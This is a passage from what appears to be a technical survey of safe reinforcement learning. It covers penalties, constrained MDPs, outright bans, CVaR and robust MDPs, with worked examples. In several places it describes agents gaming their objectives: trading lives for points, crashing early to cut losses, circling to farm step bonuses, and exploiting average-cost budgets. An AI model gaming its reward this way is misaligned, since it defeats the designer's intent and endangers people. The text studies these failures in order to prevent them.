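Even a penalty of the right size can lose its effect as training continues. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Gao and colleagues, 2016) examines this problem in deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that learn to estimate the value of each action from a store of the agent's experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, catastrophes become a tiny share of that store, and hardly anything in the training keeps the network's estimates for dangerous situations low. The estimates drift, the agent returns to dangerous situations, and it has to learn to avoid the catastrophe again. An agent with a separate table entry for every state would not have this problem, because learning about one state would not change its estimates for the others.

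Lipton and colleagues demonstrated it with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, moves left or right by about 0.01 at a time, and earns more the higher it stands. If it goes past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. The solution is to move right when the player is below a certain position and left when it is above. The network quickly learned this rule almost perfectly. With more training, it switched back and forth between that rule and always moving right, and the rate of falls settled at a constant level.

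Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates how likely a state is to lead to a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the program labels the last k states of the episode as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The second network always trains on equal numbers of both, so its training data contain plenty of danger however rarely the agent now meets any. The Q-network then adjusts its estimate for the action it took towards

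r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λd(s′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there, d(s′) is the estimated danger, and λ sets the strength of the fear. With λ = 40, the agent receives a 12-point penalty for moving into a state with an estimated danger of 0.3. It receives this penalty for getting close to a catastrophe, without having to go through another one.

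In Adventure Seeker, with k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing an ordinary Q-network its old catastrophes more often did not help.

The second test was Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. An ordinary network typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With fear and a short k, some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, but others did badly because their danger networks detected danger only in the last five steps, when the pole could no longer be saved. The researchers therefore raised k to 20. Because early episodes lasted fewer than 20 steps, this setting at first labelled everything as dangerous, so they had to increase the fear gradually over a million steps.

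Lipton and colleagues then tried three Atari games with k = 5 and λ = 0.5, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with fear did much better at Asteroids and Freeway. At Seaquest, they scored far more points but died about as often as before. The researchers suspected that these agents were trading lives for points, as any agent does when pC is smaller than b.

The paper proves that fear lowers the average reward per step by at most λε if the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its steps in states that the second network flags as dangerous. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. The more serious weakness is that the second network learns about danger from catastrophes that have already happened. Intrinsic fear stops an agent from repeating a mistake, which is useful if the agent can survive making it once. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*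 (2025) extends the idea with a fear signal that draws on the agent's memory.

### When crashing is the better deal

Many training environments end the episode as soon as the agent fails. If the agent loses reward at every step, failing early can give it a higher total reward than continuing. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, to encourage it to hurry, and is 100 steps from its goal. It would lose 100 points by walking there. If a crash loses only 10 points and ends the episode, the robot maximizes its reward by crashing immediately. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, walking still loses about 63 points, so crashing is still better. This remains true if the robot receives 50 points for reaching the goal.

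The opposite happens when the agent earns some reward at every step. A crash then deprives the agent of all later reward, so a separate penalty may be unnecessary. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained a driving agent whose ordinary reward could not fall below zero, and the agent learned to drive safely even with a crash penalty of zero, as long as a crash ended all further reward. Thomas and colleagues deliberately removed a similar effect from their walking tasks. The standard versions give the robot a constant bonus for every step it stays on its feet, which already discourages falling.

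Such a bonus does not fix every task. If the robot that loses 1 point per step received a bonus of 2, it would gain 1 point per step and might walk in circles to avoid reaching the goal. A safer fix is to keep penalizing the agent after a failure. By the rule that Thomas and colleagues derived, the penalty must be just over 1 per step, forever, if rewards lie between −1 and 0 and failure comes one step after the mistake. That is equivalent to a single penalty of about 101 at the moment of failure, ten times the penalty under which crashing was attractive.

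### A separate budget for harm

A designer who sets a penalty has to express harm in units of reward. It is often easier to say how much harm is acceptable. A constrained Markov decision process lets the designer do this by adding a cost to the usual states, actions and rewards. The agent receives both a reward and a cost at each step, such as 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the problem as maximising the expected return J(π) over all policies π that satisfy

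J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_C(π) is the expected total of the costs, discounted like the rewards, and d is the safety budget. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, argues that most problems people want to solve are easiest to specify with more than one objective.

The usual way to solve the problem turns the budget back into a price. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises

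J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. (It has nothing to do with the λ of intrinsic fear.) The designer does not choose this price. As Bista explains, the algorithm learns it, raising it when the cost is above the budget and letting it fall when the cost is below. *SGPC* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the algorithm learns separate estimates of reward and cost and then takes turns updating the policy and the multiplier. The multiplier changes by

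λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α is a step size. For example, a warehouse robot may have two collisions per episode on average. At present it has five, λ is 1, and α is 0.1. The new multiplier is 1 + 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 1.3. A shortcut that earns 1.25 points and causes one extra collision was worth taking at the old price and no longer is. If the robot now becomes so careful that it averages one collision, the multiplier drops to 1.2, and the shortcut pays again.

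This back-and-forth is a well-known problem: the multiplier responds to past costs and the policy takes time to respond to the multiplier, so both tend to overshoot. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out another cause. For a policy with average cost c and budget d, the best multiplier minimises λ(d − c). This expression is linear in λ, so the best multiplier is zero when the cost is just under budget and the maximum allowed when it is just over. Adding a squared term makes the multiplier change smoothly.

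Thermostats and autopilots have similar problems, and several methods borrow engineers' solutions to them. Bista describes one by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, which also considers the violation's current size and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of whatever else is disturbing the constrained quantity, and reports less oscillation in simulated tasks. A single penalty weight can also be too high in a safe corridor and too low beside a staircase. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains a network that sets a weight for each state. Such a network can generalise badly and set the weight too high for safe places near a hazard. It also adds another source of instability, which the paper counters with a squared penalty that takes effect immediately.

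None of these methods prevents the first violations. The multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget, and it depends on measurements that are unreliable for rare events. Suppose the budget is 0.01 deaths per episode and the agent's true rate is 0.02. Then 13% of 100-episode batches will contain no deaths, and after each of these the algorithm will lower the penalty for a death.

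Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy along the way to stay close to the budget. Their method, constrained policy optimisation, was the first general-purpose algorithm of this kind with such a guarantee for neural networks. It changes the policy only a little at a time, and uses data from the current policy to choose a change that should raise the reward and keep the cost within d. Because the prediction is approximate, the cost can exceed the budget by up to

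√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the change and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action shifts the expected cost. For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the possible excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a total discounted cost above 100, so with these settings the guarantee rules out nothing.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a tighter guarantee. If the first policy is safe, with high probability every later one stays within the limit plus a margin that shrinks as the agent runs more episodes between updates. But by their formula, estimating the probability of failure to within one percentage point, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per update, takes at least 166,000 episodes each time. An agent that fails in 1% of them would fail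 1,660 times before its first update. They ran the training in simulation and then used the finished policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. They acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

### What a limit on average harm allows

A budget of 0.01 deaths per episode permits an average of one death every hundred episodes. It therefore also permits an accident that kills a hundred people once every 10,000 episodes. An agent that uses its whole budget still meets the designer's specification.

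If the algorithm discounts costs like rewards, with γ = 0.99, a death 500 steps from now counts as 0.0066 of a death. A policy that is certain to kill someone at that point therefore satisfies a cost limit of 0.01. For irreversible harm, the designer should count costs without discounting them, which is possible when episodes have a fixed length.

Mestres and colleagues stress that limiting expected cost differs from limiting the probability of failure. Suppose each step in a forbidden area adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is an average of 1 per episode. One robot takes one step in the area in every episode. Another stays out in 99 episodes out of 100 and spends 100 steps there in the remaining one. Both average exactly 1 per episode, though the first enters the area in every episode and the second in only 1% of them. A designer who wants violations in at most 1% of episodes could lower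 the limit to 0.01, which would work because every episode with a violation has a cost of at least 1. But it would also exclude the second robot, which already meets the requirement. Mestres and colleagues' method lets the designer limit the probability directly. Other methods limit the average of the worst outcomes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version that requires the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, so an episode below the limit cannot offset one that exceeds it. Setting the limit to zero amounts to banning harm, and no policy can satisfy that constraint if every available policy carries some risk of harm.

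Massiani and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, the right penalty can replace a budget of zero. For any other budget, this can fail. In their example, an agent can choose a safe action that earns no reward or a risky action that earns some, and the budget allows the risky action a tenth of the time. If the penalty is below 10, the agent does best by always taking the risk, and if it is above 10, by never taking it. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, including always taking the risk. No penalty therefore makes the policy the designer wanted the only optimal one, and a learning algorithm that finds the correct penalty may still end up with an unsafe policy.

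### Forbidding actions outright

Penalties allow a catastrophe if the agent gains enough from it, and budgets allow a limited number of them. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that designers should forbid certain actions whatever the agent expects to gain. One reason is that when an agent concludes that the best plan involves killing millions of people, it is far more likely that something is wrong with the agent than that the plan is right. For instance, if such a plan were right in one case in 10,000 and the agent wrongly recommended it in one case in 100, about 99% of its recommendations would be mistakes. A ban would forgo almost no benefit and prevent nearly all of the harm.

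The same reasoning applies to exploration. The agent loses the chance to learn about the forbidden actions, but these are almost never the best ones, so the information would have little value. A large penalty protects less well than a ban. If C is a million, an agent that overestimates some reward at 20,000 would accept a 1% risk of catastrophe to get it.

The standard objection is that every action carries some risk, since even driving to the supermarket could kill somebody. A ban on any risk of killing would stop the agent from doing anything, while a ban only on actions that are certain to kill would permit almost everything. Barrington proposes calculating the expected violation, such as the expected number of deaths, and rounding it to the nearest multiple of some amount. The agent then chooses between actions with the same rounded figure by their ordinary value. If it rounds to the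 nearest 0.01 deaths, a drive with a one-in-ten-million risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so the agent may drive. A rule that ignored small probabilities would treat an action with the same chance of killing a billion people the same way, but under Barrington's rule its expected toll is 100 deaths, so the agent must not take it if a safer action is available.

An agent that follows this rule does not maximise any expected value. Barrington illustrates this with Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He aims a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing kills Amber but not firing lets many other people die. Otherwise, firing only frightens Amber. Ronnie's duty would forbid him to fire if he were sure the chamber in position was loaded, and he would have no reason to fire if he were sure it was empty. But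 if a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, he should fire when he does not know, because enough lives may depend on it. Barrington accepts this result, since the agent is supposed to judge actions by more than the value of their outcomes.

A more practical difficulty is that an agent can split a large risk into small ones. Under the rule above, a 0.4% risk of killing one person rounds to zero, but an agent that takes such a risk 1,000 times has a 98% chance of killing someone. Barrington suggests finer rounding for an agent that has already taken risks, so that it is allowed less risk later. This in effect gives the agent a lifetime safety budget, and somebody has to decide how large it is.

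The agent also has to learn a ban through training. Barrington gives the example of a painkiller that cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary agent learns from the outcome, so it receives a reward if the patient lives. Barrington would penalise the agent for prescribing the drug even when the patient gets better. This would also reduce the variance that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned about. For a shortcut with a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, a penalty of 4 on every attempt gives the same expected penalty as 4,000 for each catastrophe, and the agent learns it after a few tries without an accident. However, somebody has to know the risk in advance. Barrington concedes that an agent that learns risks from how often things happen must learn these frequencies before it can learn the ban.

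Another possibility is to split the agent into one part that looks for the action with the highest reward and another that rejects any action that is too risky. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already designed a similar system for a car. A learned policy decides which cars to overtake or give way to and how fast to go. A separate planner, which does not learn, turns these decisions into a path and rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to another vehicle. The car can therefore learn to merge in heavy traffic without a crash penalty so large that it makes the return unusable. Its safety depends on how well the designers chose the constraints and how well the planner predicts where other cars will go.

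A very large penalty comes close to a ban, but it works badly for risk that the agent cannot avoid. If each step of normal work has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and the penalty is a billion points, the expected penalty is 1,000 points per step, and the agent does best to stay switched off. Bans are better suited to actions that a designer can name and that are practically never right, such as starting a saw while someone is within reach of it. The designer still needs a penalty or a budget for the remaining risk, because the agent cannot avoid all of it.

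## Optimising the worst outcomes instead of the average

A penalty lowers the reward for a catastrophe, but the agent still judges each policy by its average return. A designer can instead leave the rewards alone and change the criterion so that bad outcomes get more weight than they have in the average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes several ways to do this. Most of them need the probabilities of the outcomes, or enough samples to estimate them, but an agent that considers only the worst case just needs to know which outcomes are possible.

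The criteria can disagree completely. Suppose an agent has to choose among three policies:

- Policy A always returns 5.
- Policy B usually returns 10 but has a 2% chance of returning −50.
- Policy C usually returns 12 but has a 0.1% chance of returning −1,000.

The table below compares them. CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst given share of outcomes.

| Measure | A | B | C |
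|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5 | 8.8 | 11.0 |
| Worst case | 5 | −50 | −1,000 |
| Variance | 0 | 71 | 1,023 |
| Probability of a disaster | 0 | 2% | 0.1% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 5 | −14 | −8.2 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 5 | −50 | −89 |

### Worst cases, variances and probabilities

Heger proposed in 1994 that an agent should choose the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over ω of R(π, ω)

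where ω is any sequence of events that can happen under the policy π, and R(π, ω) is the return in that case. (Another version takes the worst case over several possible models of the world.) In Heger's own example, one policy returns 311 + 2γ on average but can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the other always returns 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises the average accepts the risk for one extra point.

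Among the three policies above, Heger's criterion selects A, and it would still select A if C's disaster had a probability of one in a trillion. García and Fernández therefore call it too restrictive in general. Heger also described a softer version that ignores bad returns if their total probability is below some threshold. With a threshold of 1%, it ignores C's disaster and ranks C first.

Another approach subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

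E(R) − w Var(R)

The weight w sets how heavily the objective penalises variance. With w = 0.001 the best policy is C, with w = 0.01 it is B, and with w = 0.1 it is A. However, the penalty also applies to unusually high returns. A policy that usually returns 5 but has a 0.1% chance of returning 1,017 is never worse than A, but it has the same variance as C, so with w = 0.01 it scores −4.2, which is lower than A's score. García and Fernández add that variance can understate rare but severe events, and that finding the best policy under this criterion is computationally intractable in general.

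An exponential criterion is more sensitive to the size of a disaster. The agent maximises

−(1/k) log E[exp(−kR)]

where a larger k means more caution. When risks are small, this is close to the average minus k/2 times the variance. With k = 0.01, that approximation gives C a score of 5.9, but the exact score is about −313, because the exponential grows so fast for large losses. B wins with 8.4. García and Fernández explain why few learning agents use this criterion: the best policy can depend on the time step, and standard methods such as Q-learning do not adapt to it easily.

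A designer can also limit the probability of disaster:

P(R < c) ≤ δ

Here c is the lowest acceptable return and δ is the permitted risk. With c = 0 and δ = 0.01, the limit excludes B and allows C, which is then chosen because it has the highest average return. The size of the loss makes no difference to the limit, so C would meet it even if its disaster lost a billion points.

### How much of the tail to count

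CVaR takes both the probability and the size of bad outcomes into account, and banking regulators use it widely. The formal definition is

CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_x(R) dx

where VaR_x(R), the value at risk, is the lowest number z such that the return is z or less with probability at least x. For B and α = 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 2% that are disasters and another 3% that return 10, which gives (0.02 × (−50) + 0.03 × 10)/0.05 = −14. The same calculation for C gives −8.2. CVaR therefore ranks C above B, although C's disaster is twenty times worse.

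*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives an equivalent definition of CVaR that shows why. An opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1, and CVaR is the lowest average return the opponent can bring about. With α = 0.05, the opponent can raise the probability of B's disaster to 40% and that of C's to 2%. Each disaster then takes 20 points off the average. C has the higher CVaR because its ordinary return is higher and still occurs 98% of the time, compared with 60% for B.

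CVaR is the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0. Once α falls to 2%, B's disaster accounts for all the outcomes being averaged, so its effect stops growing. B ranks above C when α is below about 1.6%. C overtakes even the riskless policy A once α exceeds about 14.5%, so an agent that optimises the worst fifth of its outcomes would choose C, although that objective sounds cautious.

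The fraction should therefore be close to the probability of the rarest disaster that the designer wants to prevent. Even then, CVaR does not protect an agent from a danger to which the agent assigns zero probability, because the opponent can only multiply probabilities.

### When pessimism does more harm than good

Heger's learning algorithm, Q̂-learning, is a version of Q-learning for the worst case. After each step, the agent updates its estimate by

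Q̂(s, a) ← min(Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′))

Because the estimates can only fall, one unlucky result lowers the estimate for an action permanently, however well the action turns out afterwards.

García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested this algorithm in 2003 on a cliff-walking task with an element of chance, and found that its extreme pessimism did more harm than good. This is probably because, when any step can slip, the worst case on every route is a fall. The agent's estimates are then the same for a narrow ledge and a wide path, so it has no reason to choose the path.

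Gaskett's remedy was to mix the best and worst actions available in the next state. The agent adjusts its estimate towards

r + γ[(1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′)]

With β = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. Suppose the agent is in a state where its best action is worth 10 and its worst, stepping off the cliff, is worth −100. Ignoring discounting, the state is worth 10 with β = 0, −1 with β = 0.1 and −45 with β = 0.5. The agent plans as if it might take the worst action itself, much as Sarsa allows for random moves. In Gaskett's tests, β = 0.5 made the agent as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, although it did sometimes reach the goal.

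Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed another compromise, in which the agent gives more weight to results that are worse than expected and less to results that are better. García and Fernández object that any such method distorts the agent's estimates of what its actions are worth in the long run, and may make the agent overly pessimistic.

### Learning only from bad episodes

Many CVaR methods use policy gradients. The agent plays a batch of N episodes, and the algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the actions from good episodes more likely and those from bad ones less likely. For CVaR, it uses only the worst fraction α of the batch and changes the policy's parameters in the direction

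(1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − q) ∇ log π(actions in episode i)

The sum covers the episodes whose return Rᵢ is no higher than the cut-off q. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the actions taken in those episodes more likely. Since its weight, Rᵢ − q, is never positive, the update makes the policy less likely to repeat those actions, especially the ones from the worst episodes.

Learning only from the worst episodes wastes most of the data. With 400 episodes per batch and α = 0.05, the algorithm learns from the worst 20 and discards the other 380. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) identifies a more serious problem, "blindness to success". The discarded episodes include all the good ones, so the algorithm may never learn from a strategy that works.

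They demonstrated it in a maze with a short path and a long path to a goal worth 16 points. The agent loses a point for each step, up to 32 points. The short path passes a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path is better on average, but the long path has the better CVaR at α = 0.05. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes. None of these episodes was among the worst 5%, so the agent never learned to prefer that path.

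In most batches, all the worst episodes had the same return of −32, because the agent had wandered about without meeting the guard or reaching the goal. The cut-off q was then also −32, so every Rᵢ − q was zero and the policy stopped changing. Greenberg and colleagues proved that such a deadlock is hard to escape. If a share g of the episodes has the same lowest return, and g is larger than α, the probability of getting out within n updates is at most

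n exp(−2N(g − α)²)

For N = 400, g = 0.25 and α = 0.05, the probability is below one in ten million even after a million updates.

The remedy has two parts. The agent starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of training. The algorithm also chooses difficult conditions more often, such as a guard who is usually present, and corrects for this when it updates the policy. The agent learned the long path only when both parts were used. With only the gradual narrowing, it learned the short path, and with only the difficult conditions, it still failed to learn from successful episodes.

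The method also worked in a driving game, where the agent had to follow an erratic car that occasionally braked hard. With α = 0.01, it reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods and avoided the rare accidents that an ordinary agent had. The standard CVaR method did worse than the ordinary agent even on CVaR, the measure it was meant to improve. In a third test, the agent rented servers for a website with sudden peaks in demand. The standard CVaR agent kept eight servers running constantly, while the new one normally ran five and added more when needed.

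Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode but count any return above a cap C as equal to C. The agent maximises

E[min(R, C)]

They proved that this gives a policy with the best possible CVaR if the cap C equals the value at risk of such a policy. Return above the cap doesn't raise the score, so the agent can do better only by improving its bad outcomes. Among the three policies, A has the best CVaR at α = 0.05, and its value at risk is 5. With a cap of 5, policy A scores 5, policy B scores 3.9 and policy C scores just under 4. With a cap of 7, policy C scores about 6 and has the highest score.

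The designer does not know the right cap in advance, so the algorithm estimates it during training and never lets it fall below a minimum that the designer sets. In a harder version of the guarded maze, all six training runs with return capping found the long path. A stronger version of the standard CVaR method found it in two of six runs, and the original version never reached the goal. Mead and colleagues did not compare return capping with Greenberg and colleagues' method, which, unlike return capping, needs some control over conditions such as the guard.

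The results depended on the minimum cap. In the maze, a high minimum led the agent to settle on the short path. In a simulated moon landing, the method worked reliably only when the minimum came from an ordinary agent, which had to be trained separately for 400,000 steps.

### Learning the whole distribution of harm

An agent can also learn the distribution of possible outcomes for each action and calculate CVaR from that. This is especially useful with a safety budget, because many episodes can exceed the budget even when the average cost is within it. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) gives an example with two steps. At each step, the agent can move, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay where it is, which brings neither. The budget is an average cost of 1.8 per episode. The best policy within that budget is to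 move with probability 0.9 at each step. The agent then moves twice in 81% of episodes, for a cost of 2, which exceeds 1.8.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, had developed a method called worst-case soft actor-critic to deal with this problem. An actor-critic method trains an actor, which is the policy, together with critics that estimate the consequences of each action. "Soft" means that the actor also receives credit for varying its actions, which helps it to explore. WCSAC has a separate critic for harm, and this critic learns both the mean Q and the variance V of the future cost. If the costs follow a normal distribution, the average over the worst fraction α is

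Γ = Q + √V φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹(α) is the point below which a fraction α of it lies. For example, suppose the mean cost is 10 and the standard deviation is 4. Γ is then about 13.2 for α = 0.5 and 17.0 for α = 0.1. With a budget of 15, the action is acceptable in the first case and too risky in the second. When Γ exceeds the budget, the algorithm raises the price of harm, just as the Lagrangian methods do when the average cost is too high.

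Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazardous area. Each step in the area had a cost of 1, the budget was 15, and an episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. They trained each agent three times, for three million steps each time, and then ran 300 test episodes per method. The last column gives the average reward.

| Agent | Average cost | Average cost in the worst tenth of episodes | Reward |
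|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 49.1 | 431.6 | −20.10 |
| No limit on cost | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| Limit on the average | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The agent with a limit on its average cost met that limit, but nearly all the cost came from a tenth of its episodes, where it averaged almost ten times the limit. In the worst tenth of episodes, its cost was higher than that of the agent with no limit. Only WCSAC with α = 0.1 kept the average cost in the worst tenth below 15, and it earned the lowest reward of the trained agents. However, WCSAC with α = 0.9 had lower costs and a higher reward than the agent with the average limit, although their objectives are nearly the same. With three training runs per method,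 some of the differences may be due to chance.

The normal distribution can be a poor approximation for rare disasters. Policy C has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 32, so a normal distribution puts the average of its worst 0.1% at about −97, when it is actually −1,000. Yang's dissertation therefore also uses a critic that assumes no particular shape for the distribution. This network takes a fraction, such as 0.9, and estimates the cost that 90% of outcomes stay below. For this fraction, training penalises underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, which pushes the network towards the right value. Averaging its estimates for the highest fractions gives the CVaR. Yang found that this version behaved more conservatively and adapted better to complex environments.

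### Plans that change after bad luck

Optimising CVaR can lead an agent to abandon its plan halfway through an episode. Suppose an agent optimises the average of its worst 10% of returns. It has a 90% chance of a good start, which leads to a return of 100. After a bad start, it can play safe and get 0, or gamble, with an 80% chance of 30 and a 20% chance of −50.

Before the episode, the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly those with a bad start. Gambling averages 14 across these outcomes and playing safe gives 0, so the agent plans to gamble. After a bad start, the agent looks at the worst 10% of what can still follow. Gambling gives −50 in those cases, so the agent now prefers to play safe.

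This is called time inconsistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the condition that rules it out: if two plans give the same reward at the current step, and one is no riskier than the other from the next step onward, that plan must also be no riskier from the current step onward.

One solution is to hold the agent to its original plan. It then has to remember how the episode has gone, for example by tracking the reward so far or a changing risk level. In the example above, a bad start raises α from 0.1 to 1, so the agent should maximise its average from there, and it gambles as planned.

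For years, researchers used the changing risk level to calculate policies for all values of α at once, until Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that the standard algorithm does not always return the best policy. Godbout and Durand explained that the algorithm evaluates each combination of state and risk level separately, so its assumptions about bad luck can contradict one another over a whole episode. As a result, it may overestimate a policy's CVaR. They also found a decision process in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level the designer needs.

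The alternative is to apply CVaR at every step to the CVaR of what follows. The agent then never has a reason to change its plan, but *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that the resulting number is hard to interpret. Suppose an agent has an independent 10% chance of losing a point at each of ten steps. In the worst 10% of episodes, it loses about 2.85 points on average. If it applies CVaR at each step, it plans for a loss of 10 points, which happens in one in ten billion episodes.

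CVaR can also score a wasteful choice as highly as a good one. In the gambling example, the agent could waste half of its 100 points after a good start without changing the average of the worst 10%. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) shows that adding some weight on the ordinary average prevents this, because every improvement then raises the objective.

The better solution depends on what the designer cares about. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) compares both kinds of agent in finance, where a trader may have to justify each decision when making it. If a robot can destroy itself in any episode, a limit on whole episodes is easier to state and check, provided the robot keeps following its original plan after bad luck.

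### Disasters on the way to a cautious policy

An agent may suffer many disasters before it learns a cautious policy. Until C's first disaster, C appears to always return 12. Its observed variance is zero and its observed worst case is 12, so an agent that relies on its own samples ranks C first under every criterion above and can discover the risk only by losing 1,000 points.

García and Fernández make the same objection to a method by Geibel and Wysotzki, which subtracts a multiple of the probability of ending in an error state. The agent has to reach error states repeatedly to estimate that probability, and García and Fernández give helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies as examples of such states.

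Greenberg and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 episodes in the maze. Their remedy deliberately made the guard appear more often or impose a larger penalty. With real cars, the same approach would mean practising more often in the most dangerous traffic. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a smaller α led to fewer violations during training, but at first the robot sometimes got stuck in the hazardous area.

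Guarding against rarer disasters also takes far more data. In *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) proved that when an agent applies CVaR at every step, the number of samples it needs grows with 1/α², where α is the fraction of worst outcomes considered. A designer who went from the worst 5% of outcomes to the worst 0.1% to guard against C's disaster would therefore need 2,500 times as many samples. The result also assumes that the agent can sample any action in any state at any time, including the fatal ones.

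## Planning for errors in the agent's model and in its reward

CVaR and most other criteria for bad outcomes protect an agent against bad luck, but they take the probabilities as given. An agent that has estimated those probabilities from a few dozen trials may have them wrong. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) uses "uncertainty" for chance with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities. A fair roulette wheel involves only uncertainty, while a homemade wheel also involves ambiguity until people have spun it many times.

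Errors in the agent's model can change which policy is best, as policies A and B from the previous section show. A always returns 5, while B usually returns 10 but has a 2% chance of returning −50, so B averages 8.8. If the 2% is only an estimate from one disaster in 50 trials, the true probability could well be 5%, and it might even be 10%. At 10%, B averages only 4 and A is the better choice. *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) warns that the best policy may be very sensitive to such errors, and that in many practical problems the estimates are far from accurate.

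### The worst plausible model

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single model of the environment with a set of models, 𝒫. The agent looks for

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

where R(π, P) is the average return of policy π if model P is correct. Heger's criterion used the worst event that could happen, however unlikely. This one uses the worst model, and within each model the agent still averages over good and bad luck.

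The worst-case return is a guarantee only if the true model is in the set. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), if a set built from data has a 95% chance of containing the true model, there is at least a 95% chance that the policy's true average return is no lower than the worst case the agent planned for. A larger set is more likely to contain the true model, but a set of all possible models would include one in which B always ends in disaster, and a similar model for almost every other action. The agent would then avoid every action whose result it did not already know.

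Iyengar sized the set by the amount of data. For each state and action, it contains every distribution p over next states that satisfies

Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/p̂(s′)) ≤ c/(2n)

Here p̂ is the estimate from n trials, and the left side measures how far p is from that estimate. The constant c depends on the number of possible outcomes and the confidence level. With two outcomes, it is 3.84 for 95% confidence and 10.83 for 99.9%. The table applies the formula to policy B, with disasters in 2% of trials in every row.

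| Trials | Confidence | Highest plausible risk of disaster | B's average at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 2.9% | 8.2 |
| 50 | 95% | 7.0% | 5.8 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 11.4% | 3.2 |

The agent chooses B in the first two rows and A in the third, so the designer's choice of confidence level can affect the agent's decision as much as the data can.

Iyengar tested the method on random problems with 100 or 200 states, in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward or take a penalty and continue. At 95% confidence, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated model was exactly right, but more than two and a half times as much under the worst models in the set. The two policies seemed to differ in only a few critical states, which would explain why the robust policy gave up so little reward for so much protection.

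The best way to build the uncertainty set depends on what the designer knows. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds it by mixing a few known regimes, such as different patterns of customer demand. If the regimes are alike, the set is small and the policy is mildly cautious.

### What makes robust planning practical

The agent can plan backwards from the end of the task, as in an ordinary decision process, but with the worst distribution at each step:

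V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r + γV(s′)]

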